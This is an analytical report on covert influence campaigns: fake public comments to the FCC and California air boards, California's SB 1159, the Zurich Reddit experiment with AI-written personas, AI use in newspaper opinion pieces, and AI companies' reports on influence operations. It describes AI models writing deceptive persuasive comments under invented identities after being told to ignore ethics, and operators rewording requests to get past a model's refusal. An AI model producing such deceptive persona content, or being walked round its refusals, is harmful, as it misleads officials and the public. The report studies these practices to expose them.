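About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the coalition paid $4.2 million for them, or about 49 cents each. The insurers who annoyed Senator Bentsen in 1985 paid more than three dollars for each piece of mail, if all their reported spending went on mail.

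According to MediaPost, the coalition and three of the country's biggest broadband companies funded the FCC comment campaign and hired a lobbying firm. The firm hired lead generators, companies that collect the names and contact details of potential customers. Common Dreams (2021) notes that James did not directly name the companies that paid. The coalition's members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, but membership alone does not show which three companies contributed.

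The organisers mainly wanted a large number of comments. According to the internal documents quoted in Fortune (2021), they hoped to show "widespread grassroots support" for the repeal and so give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover".

The lead generators were supposed to attract real supporters by offering gift cards and entries in prize draws. Instead, nearly all of them made up responses. They copied names and addresses they had collected earlier and said these people had agreed to join the campaign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). One company used personal data that had been stolen and posted online.

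Little effort went into writing the fake comments. Many were identical, and others differed only in small substitutions, such as "FCC" for the commission's full name, according to Schneier on Security's *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021). A language model would have made the comments more convincing but hardly any cheaper, because the industry was paying for what it took to be supporters, not for the writing.

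A college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million more fake comments, these in support of net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Five years before ChatGPT was released, one person had almost matched the output of the broadband industry's $4.2 million campaign. Together, the student and the industry account for about 90% of the fake comments.

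### Who paid the penalties

Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay a combined $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The total was slightly more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign. The three companies also promised to reform how they run advocacy campaigns, Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports.

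The broadband companies paid no penalty. James criticised them for ignoring warning signs and hiding their involvement, but found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud". Her office therefore wrote that it had "not found that these parties violated New York law", as quoted by Law&Crime.

The lead generators were penalised for impersonating people, not for hiding the sponsor. If they had done the work honestly, millions of real people might have sent the FCC a prepared comment in return for a chance to win a prize, and the FCC still would not have known that the broadband industry had organised the campaign. The long chain of contractors also protected the broadband companies, which could say they did not know what their subcontractors were doing. A duty to disclose who funded the comments would have been harder to escape by pleading ignorance, because the companies knew they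 were paying for the campaign even if they did not know the comments were fake.

### A vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025 its board voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog.

The rules set targets for manufacturers to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Households could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases.

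Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired a Washington company called CiviClick to generate the emails. CiviClick advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In August 2025 Klink took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, a magazine for political consultants. He said CiviClick had guaranteed certain results and reached its targets early in both rounds of outreach. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If so, and if each supporter sent one email, about 4% of the people contacted responded.

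The Los Angeles Times revealed the campaign's scale in February 2026, in a story that Government Technology also ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the agency's spokeswoman would not say whether they had.

There were other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people took part in the meeting, and many opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and electrical work. Lobbying had weakened the rules before the vote. An environmental campaigner complained in Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* that the rules had started out as a zero-emission standard but no longer were one.

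Klink has given two accounts of how much the emails mattered. In the sponsored article, he said the platform "made the ultimate difference". He told the Los Angeles Times that the campaign was part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. The first account helps sell CiviClick's services and the second makes the opposition look broader, so neither is reliable evidence of the emails' effect. The emails could still have mattered, since two members changing sides would have reversed the vote.

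### Whether AI wrote the emails

Whether AI wrote the emails is disputed, although accounts of the case often treat it as settled. The Los Angeles Times initially suggested that CiviClick had used AI, but acknowledged that it was unclear how. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI to write them, both to the newspaper and to Takemura. He confirmed that his company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, but said it had not used them in this campaign.

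*Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE, explains how CiviClick's tools work. The platform asks a supporter questions, such as how a tax increase would affect her budget, and drafts an email from her answers. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. If CiviClick used only the prediction tool in Southern California, AI would have helped choose the senders but would not have written their messages.

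The agency examined the emails' language and metadata (the technical details attached to a message) and found them suspicious, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of Clevinger's denial, though nobody has published evidence that disproves it.

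Later accounts state the claim more confidently. In June 2026, associations of California cities and counties wrote to a committee of the state legislature that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails", and that "many" of the supposed senders were unaware of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes the letter. The agency's check found three people who were unaware of the emails sent in their names.

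### Whether the senders agreed

That check began because the emails looked odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a platform might send all its users' messages from one account. Whoever wrote the message to Nastri was careless, but a real opponent of the rules could have signed it without reading it closely.

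Staff contacted 172 people (Planning Magazine rounds this to 175) to ask whether they had sent the emails in their names. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, and 60% of 20,000 would be 12,000 forged emails. But even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the usual 95% margin of error would run from about 15% to 95%, or from roughly 3,000 emails to 19,000. They were not a random sample, because they had chosen to reply. The result depends almost entirely on the other 167 people:

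| If, among the 167 who did not reply, | share of the 172 who never wrote | the same share of 20,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| everyone had sent the email | 1.7% | about 350 |
| the share was the same as among the five who replied | 60% | 12,000 |
| nobody had sent the email | 98.8% | about 19,800 |

It is hard to guess which way the replies are skewed. A person who discovers that someone has used her name may be angry enough to answer, while one who did send the email has little reason to. But someone who has never heard of the rules might mistake the agency's question for spam. Some of those who denied writing may also have clicked on a prepared message months earlier and forgotten.

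A Sierra Club campaigner contacted people on the list and reached four, who all said they had not sent an email. Adding them to the agency's five would not improve the estimate, because his group had a stake in the result and it is unclear how he chose the names. The denials are still reason enough to investigate. A website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, now lets people search for their own names among the comments. This should turn up more denials, but it will not yield a rate either, because people who remember writing have no need to search.

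CiviClick denies that it sent any email without the sender's consent. Klink said the company had educated residents about the rules and made it "easy for them to voice their concerns directly to board members". If the 20,000 people did consent, they were like the policyholder who signs her insurer's draft, and the campaign hid only its sponsor.

### Who paid Klink

Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign and how much it had cost. At the 2017 price of 49 cents a comment, 20,000 emails would have cost less than $10,000, but the actual cost could be much higher, since CiviClick says it contacted half a million people.

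Some suspect the gas industry because Klink, who runs his own firm, Klink Campaigns, is also a partner at California Strategies, one of the state's largest lobbying firms. Its clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. This is known from state lobbying records, so a disclosure rule has already been of some use. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients, including the California Apartment Association and various energy groups, and Klink may have run the campaign through his own firm for someone who is not among them. The records connect Klink to the owner of SoCalGas but do not show that it paid for the emails.

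SoCalGas had already opposed the rules under its own name in an October 2024 letter to the board, *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), which warned of "significant burdens for consumers". Takemura reports that the company and its allies also urged mayors and other officials to write letters and pass resolutions against the rules, and says they spread misleading information. Board members who read the company's letter could see that it came from a business with a clear motive to oppose the rules, but they could not tell from the 20,000 emails whose interests those served, whoever paid for them.

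James could trace the money behind the 2017 comments because her office had the organisers' documents. The reporters in Los Angeles could only ask Klink, who did not have to answer.

### The Bay Area emails

In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a smaller campaign aimed at the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution in nine counties around San Francisco. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of fossil fuel companies, had obtained 85 emails to the district's board members through a public records request. The emails appeared to come from residents and called for studies of the economic and social effects of the district's regulations, although the district already has to conduct such studies.

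The Chronicle confirmed that at least ten people had not consented to the emails sent in their names, according to a press release that CleanTechnica republished as *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026). One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Ten out of 85 is about 12%, the minimum share for this set of emails. These confirmations are much better evidence of impersonation than the five replies in Southern California, even though this campaign seems to have been far smaller.

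The emails went through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. As with CiviClick, this does not establish that AI wrote them.

More is known about the organisers of this campaign than about those in Southern California. The Sierra Club (2026) says the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by a business group called the Bay Area Council, ran the campaign. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Council itself paid the software company. The Council's members include Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, the utility PG&E, and the Western States Petroleum Association.

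Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. A caption in the article goes further, stating that Chevron "helped back an AI campaign". But the Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began. The money could have paid an earlier bill or funded the Council's continuing, open lobbying against the rules. The Council's spokesman did not respond when Green asked what the money was for, and Chevron did not comment.

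One of the rules the Council opposed would have required new water heaters to emit no nitrogen oxides from January 2027. On 4 November 2026 the Bay Area Air District's board postponed this requirement by a year, according to the district's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). It also exempted owners with low incomes and homes without enough space or electrical capacity. CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026) reports that the vote was 16 to 1 and that up to half of the owners who replace a gas water heater may be able to avoid switching to an electric one.

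The board raised its questions about cost in May, two months after the Chronicle's report gave its members good reason to distrust the emails, so the questions don't necessarily show that the fake emails worked. Many real people may agree with the argument in a forged letter. The forgery misleads officials about how many people cared enough to write, but it doesn't change how much a heat pump costs, so the board could still have reason to ask about it.

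### Two replies in North Carolina

CiviClick also faces questions in North Carolina, where officials received mass emails in 2025 supporting a proposed gas pipeline. Takemura, citing E&E News, writes that two county commissioners replied to people they took for constituents. Those people had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

Replying to constituents is a simple way to check whether they sent the emails attributed to them. These commissioners were not trying to investigate anything, but their replies gave the supposed senders a chance to object. An official who receives 20,000 emails cannot reply to all of them, but could reply to a few hundred chosen at random and telephone those who do not answer. The South Coast agency's sample of 172 would have produced a useful estimate if most of the people in it had replied.

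### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* says it was unknown who had funded the campaign, whose identities it had used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law. In March, Bay Area groups made a similar request to Bonta and three district attorneys.

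On 18 March, state lawmakers also urged the attorney general to investigate the campaign. Senator Ben Allen said Californians deserved to know "who was behind it and whose interests they were serving", according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No prosecutor had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared that month.

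Nastri told the South Coast agency's board in March that staff were considering a more "aggressive" way to check the existing emails and a secure portal for future ones. By June the agency was also considering a system to verify that a human had submitted each comment. Other agencies were thinking about screening out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Goddard, 2026).

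Such a screen would not have stopped the lead generators of 2017, because they copied their text. Plummer, who wants an investigation, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies introduce in response will discourage people from taking part.

### California's new law

The clearest official response so far is a state law, SB 1159. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 30 September, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

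Most of the law is about who counts as a member of the public. Several California statutes on open meetings, public records and rulemaking give rights to a "person", and the new law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from that term. The committee that examined the bill admitted that it was "not entirely clear" what effect this would have, since no agency was treating AI systems as people.

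The committee therefore added a prohibition. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. The section containing the ban sets no penalty. The law also protects people who use AI for their own comments, including people with disabilities, as long as they do not send many more comments than an ordinary person would.

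The ban would clearly cover a consultant who has a language model write letters and signs them with the names of people who never agreed, but not one who does the same with a copied text and a mailing list. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI, the South Coast emails would be outside the ban even if all of them were forged, though laws against fraud or identity theft might apply. The harm to people like Clewis is the same whether a machine or a person wrote the letter, but before the ban could help them, a prosecutor would have to establish how the text was produced, which the South Coast agency could not do.

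The law lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. An earlier state law requires large AI developers to provide such tools. But according to the committee, these tools are meant to check whether a developer's system made or altered a picture, video or sound recording. They would do little to help an agency that receives 20,000 suspicious emails.

SB 1159 also does not require campaigns to name who paid for them. If the law had been in force in 2025 and all 20,000 people had consented, Klink could have complied and still refused to identify his client. The law is closer to AI labelling than to sponsor disclosure because it depends on whether a machine was used.

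Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill before its final amendments. They argued that officials had no clear way to tell whether a comment came from AI and might have to interrogate commenters. Oakland Privacy added that bulk emails can be legitimate, that people can forge them without AI, and that California's open meetings law lets residents comment under an alias. If an agency tried to confirm every name, residents would lose that protection, but the sponsor of an organised campaign could still remain anonymous.

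## Undisclosed AI in online debate and newspaper opinion pages

California's new ban on using AI to invent people who write to a government agency does not cover invented people who argue on a website. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts of this kind on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The users did not know that AI had written some of the comments.

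### Invented people on Reddit

Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* Their dataset contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, although their introduction mentions 34.

The Zurich researchers tried three ways of writing the comments. Some came from general-purpose language models. For others, the models also received a profile of the user they were answering, with the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics guessed from their earlier posts. The rest came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and a language model chose which one to publish. The researchers told at least some of the models to disregard the ethics of their arguments.

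In 43% of the comments, the supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession, nationality or experience. Accounts that claimed professional authority or personal trauma particularly upset users. One fictional tech worker cited invented meetings with "construction workers who can break down complex social issues" better than most political analysts.

It is hard to judge how persuasive the comments were. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites the researchers' own report as indicating that AI comments can outperform human ones, especially when personalised. The accounts reportedly won between 6 and 12 deltas each, but these totals mean little without the success rate of human replies to similar posts. Users also asked whether the researchers could be sure they had persuaded people and not other bots. Controlled experiments, which randomly assign people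 to read different messages, are better evidence of persuasion.

The experiment had already ended when the researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, although they write in their abstract that an ethical backlash halted it. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the researchers had profiled them, and that the forum prohibited undisclosed bots. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The study's leader received a formal warning. The protest also stopped the publication of the study, and the preprint with the results came down.

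Jaidka and Ahmed had another language model label the tactics in each comment, and people checked samples of its labels. 93% of the comments contradicted or corrected the other user, though 73% also agreed with or conceded something. About 75% referred to an outside source, such as a law or a study, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Only 4% relied on formal credentials. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human comments made no claim to authority, but the comparison is rough because those studies covered different discussions.

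Some of the other findings should be read with caution. Jaidka and Ahmed list confirmation bias among the most common errors of reasoning in the comments, but by their own count it appeared in 24% of them and ranked fifth of eight. They also report that 46% of comments targeted the other user's identity, but in their published examples the words that triggered this label include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which did not refer to the people the accounts were answering.

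An astroturf campaign simulates a crowd, whereas the experiment usually showed readers a single invented person. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts hardly ever appeared together, and they argued against whatever the other user believed. A search for accounts that post the same message, like the one Schoch and colleagues ran on Twitter, would probably have found very little.

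AI labels would have been more useful here than for the forty letters about the quarry, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote a comment also knows that its author never worked in tech. But the forum already prohibited undisclosed bots, and even university researchers broke that rule.

### AI use by named authors

Newspaper readers usually know whose opinion they are reading, but not how the author wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tried to measure how often AI was involved. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022 by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal.

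They ran all of these through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels an article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. An article is mixed if some segments look human and others look machine-written. The label does not show what the AI did. In a mixed column, a chatbot may have written a paragraph from scratch or polished one the author had drafted.

Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles in the large collection as mixed or AI-generated. The rates were lower at the three national papers, but higher for opinion pieces than for news. Between June and September 2025, it flagged 4.56% of their 3,420 opinion pieces, or about 156, compared with 0.71% of their news articles. The gap was widest at the Washington Post (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the New York Times (2.94% against 1.80%). About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed.

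Most writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates of flagged pieces, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues suggest that guest contributors lack the editorial support that a newsroom gives its own writers.

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found disclosures of AI use in only seven. They found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. The articles came from the large collection, which consists mostly of local and regional papers, so the 96.5% nondisclosure rate does not apply to the national opinion pages. Russell and colleagues describe AI use there as almost completely undisclosed.

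### How often the detector is wrong

Some of the paper's authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. The company reports a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 on news text. An independent test found a rate of 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. It flagged five, or 0.1%, which is a hundred times the company's figure but still low. At that rate, three or four of the 156 flagged opinion pieces would be false alarms.

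The labels for mixed articles are less certain. When Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles, its results matched 98% of Pangram's human labels but only 78% of its AI labels. They think the two programs treat mixed text differently. If so, the count is least certain for opinion pieces, since most of those flagged were mixed. Detectors can also miss AI text, especially from models fine-tuned on human writing, such as those Dawkins and colleagues trained on tweets.

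Russell and colleagues therefore do not claim to know who wrote any particular article, and they do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Their results are much more reliable as an estimate of a trend than as evidence against any one contributor.

Correctly labelling a column as AI-written does not show that the columnist is an astroturfer. A senator who signs an article drafted by a chatbot is openly arguing for her own position, like the quarry company that prints a leaflet under its own logo. Readers may feel misled about how much of the work she did, but they know whose opinion it is. The EU's AI Act exempts text from its AI disclosure requirement if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it. If an arms company secretly paid a retired general to sign an article by its consultant, the sponsor would be hidden, but Pangram would not flag the article as long as the consultant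 wrote it without AI.

A few cases in the study are harder to classify. Pangram labelled every article in the Argonaut newspaper AI-generated, and the researchers could find no details about any of its staff. No identifiable person takes responsibility for the newspaper's opinions, but this is not evidence of a sponsor. The Calexico Chronicle published a human-written article containing a quotation that looked AI-generated, which the reporter had probably received in that form. Neither the reporter nor readers could tell from the quotation whether the person quoted had written it.

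### Bylines without authors

A fake byline can hide a sponsor. "Dr Manuel Godsin" supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and his name appeared on 53 articles online. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), neither the university's library nor Norway's research register had a record of him, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. A ChatGPT account that likely originated in Russia had generated articles that African news sites published under his name. Its user sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian from a manager, which is good evidence that somebody else was directing the work, but OpenAI did not identify the manager's employer.

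OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of category four on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. Category one covers content confined to a single community on one platform, and category four means that mainstream media have published the content. The operation did much worse on Facebook, where one of its pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

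OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a larger Iranian operation of the same type. The operation used seven invented Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The other operation in that report was Russian and relied mostly on human writers. Its operators controlled a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people to do research, apparently without telling them about Russia's involvement. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their original work. An AI label on those texts would have been inaccurate, and the staff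 could not have disclosed a sponsor they did not know about.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated the operation category five, the first it had disrupted at that level. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. The operators told their superiors that they had provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had reason to exaggerate in these reports, so the outside checks on reach are better evidence than such claims.

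The International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, also relied on human writing, but copied most of it. Of the 36 articles OpenAI examined on the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. A professor of food science appeared as an expert on migration. Researchers the institute listed say they had no affiliation with it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

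The operators asked ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but an article on the website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Most of the institute's posts attracted few views, though its associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of category three. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

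### Influence for paying clients

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. It attributes two of them to companies that sold influence as a service. Anthropic had previously banned an actor who ran more than a hundred social media bot accounts for clients, and the newer operations were larger.

Anthropic traced one such operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. It ran about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other fake accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic rated the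 operation category two, which means that its content appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Like the Bulgarian mushroom sites, they shared hosting, which allowed investigators to connect them to a single operator. The network published 318 articles about Congo, mostly favourable to its government. Anthropic thinks one or more clients may have had a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government gave instructions. The fact that an article serves somebody's interests does not prove that they paid for it, just as Gazprom's interest in a fracking ban did not prove that it paid Bulgarian protesters.

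The second commercial operation targeted Malaysia with about a thousand fake X accounts and an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that it says sold access to the system. The operators also wrote false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude refused some of their requests, they reworded them and continued. Anthropic again placed the operation in category two. The operation's own software recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure.

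The client in Malaysia is unknown too. The operators asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. This does not show that he or his office ordered them, since a company might do the same to impress a possible customer. The operators also pursued a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

OpenAI's February report compares one case to astroturfing. Several groups of users generated articles and comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested. One group, in Pakistan, was connected to a for-hire operator and received instructions from Russian-speaking users, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets in Argentina published some of the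 articles, so OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of category four. OpenAI did not establish who paid the operator in Pakistan.

The number of fake accounts is a poor guide to reach. BBS's thousand accounts rated lower than one invented person, Dr Godsin, because newspapers published him. In another case from February, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

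### Who learned of the sponsor, and how

| Case | Who was identified | Main evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | Researchers at the University of Zurich | They told the moderators after the posting had ended. | Their names, at least officially |
| Signed opinion pieces | The author, from the start | The byline | Whether anybody else paid for or directed the piece |
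| Social Research Center | Operators in Russia | Reports they wrote with ChatGPT | The superior who received the reports |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Russian prompts and traces of translation | Who directed them, and the role of the people in Israel |
| Fake news sites in 20 languages | A French advertising agency | Shared hosting and the Claude account | The clients |
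| Fake accounts in Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | The Claude account and the operators' own documents | The clients |
| Campaign for Rudnev | A for-hire operator in Pakistan and Russian-speaking users | Instructions they entered into ChatGPT | Who paid |

In the two commercial cases, Anthropic could name the intermediary but not the sponsor. The Bulgarian leak likewise exposed the agency and its comments but did not prove who had ordered them. An AI company can see what its customer types, but the customer's client may never open an account. Identifying the client would require the agency's contracts or bank records, which AI companies have no power to demand.

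State operators were sometimes easier to identify because they used AI for office work. Users in Iran repeatedly told Claude where they worked and put their institutions' names on the documents they produced. The likely Chinese contractor behind the campaign against American data centres used ChatGPT to edit work reports about its methods, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

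Olejnik argued in 2025 that covert operators would avoid AI models hosted on someone else's servers, because the provider could discover them. Many evidently used hosted models anyway. But AI companies can report only on people who use their services, so their cases are little help in estimating how many operators avoided hosted models.

Outsiders also have to take much of this evidence on trust, because the prompts are private. OpenAI depends on data centres and has an interest in showing that some of the opposition to them is foreign, though it acknowledged that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had. Independent evidence strengthens some of the other cases. Anthropic investigated a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic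 rated that operation category four because the station broadcast its content daily.

Olejnik generated 11,520 political replies with four small models on ordinary hardware, where no provider could monitor them, and found that the models could maintain an assigned political persona. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described using such locally run models in influence operations. In October 2025 he asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this because he returned later that month and asked ChatGPT to edit a status report.

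## What EU and US law requires a campaign to disclose

A public authority, unlike an AI company, can sometimes demand an influence agency's contracts if a law required the agency to disclose its client.

Suppose Bulgaria's energy ministry proposes a rule that would stop builders from connecting new homes to the gas network. A gas company pays a consultancy in Sofia €300,000 to oppose it, and the consultancy uses a language model to write 10,000 comments and 20 opinion articles. The consultancy submits 6,000 of the comments to the ministry's public consultation, under the names of people who agreed to this. It posts the rest on Facebook and under news stories, from invented accounts. It pays news sites to run five of the articles and offers the other fifteen to editors free. A retired engineer signs those fifteen for €200 each. No election is near, and none of the texts mentions the gas company.

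### Political advertising outside elections

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on political advertising, comes closest to exposing the gas company. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Besides election messages, it covers messages "liable and designed to influence" a legislative or regulatory process, from EU level down to a town council, if they come from a paid service. According to the preamble, such a process leads to a binding decision of general application. A national rule on gas connections clearly qualifies. The forty letters about the quarry might not be covered, because permission for one quarry is not a general rule.

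The regulation defines the sponsor as the person at whose request or on whose behalf somebody prepares or spreads the advertisement. The sponsor is therefore the gas company, even if only the consultancy deals with the news sites. The public must also learn which entity ultimately controls the sponsor, and who paid if the sponsor didn't. This would help reveal ownership chains like the one that led from Monitor to Tsvetan Vassilev.

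Information about the sponsor must pass through each company in the chain to the reader. The consultancy must ask the gas company to declare whether it is ordering political advertising, and the gas company is responsible for the truth of its answer. The consultancy must keep a record for seven years of what it did, what it charged, who the sponsor is, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU. It must give these details to the publisher. The publisher must label the advertisement as political, name the sponsor and the process the advertisement is meant to influence, and add or link to a notice with the amounts paid.

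This works best for the five articles that the consultancy pays news sites to run. Each site would have to print the gas company's name with the article. An honest site could still print a false name, because the sponsor is responsible for declaring its identity accurately. The publisher only has to make sure the label is complete and the sums are right. The consultancy must ask the company to correct a declaration only if it is "manifestly erroneous", meaning the error is obvious without research.

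The rules are harder to apply to the fifteen free articles. Editorial content is normally exempt, but not when a third party pays for its preparation or placement, as the gas company does. The articles are therefore political advertising, although the editors do not know it and have received no money. An outlet counts as a publisher under the regulation only if it provides an advertising service, and a newspaper that prints a free contribution arguably does not. In that case, the consultancy would keep its records but have no publisher to send them to, and readers would see only the engineer's name.

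The regulation also exempts opinions people express in a personal capacity, unless they are paid to do so. This exemption does not cover the 4,000 online comments, because the consultancy is paid and the supposed commenters do not exist. Facebook does not have to label the comments, however, because a platform that carries a post free of charge is not providing an advertising service. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidance to support implementation of Regulation on transparency* (2025) also notes that the Commission's guidelines do not treat platforms as publishers of content that users upload directly. The consultancy posts the comments, so it appears to be their publisher and would have to put the gas company's name on all 4,000, which would defeat the purpose of the campaign.

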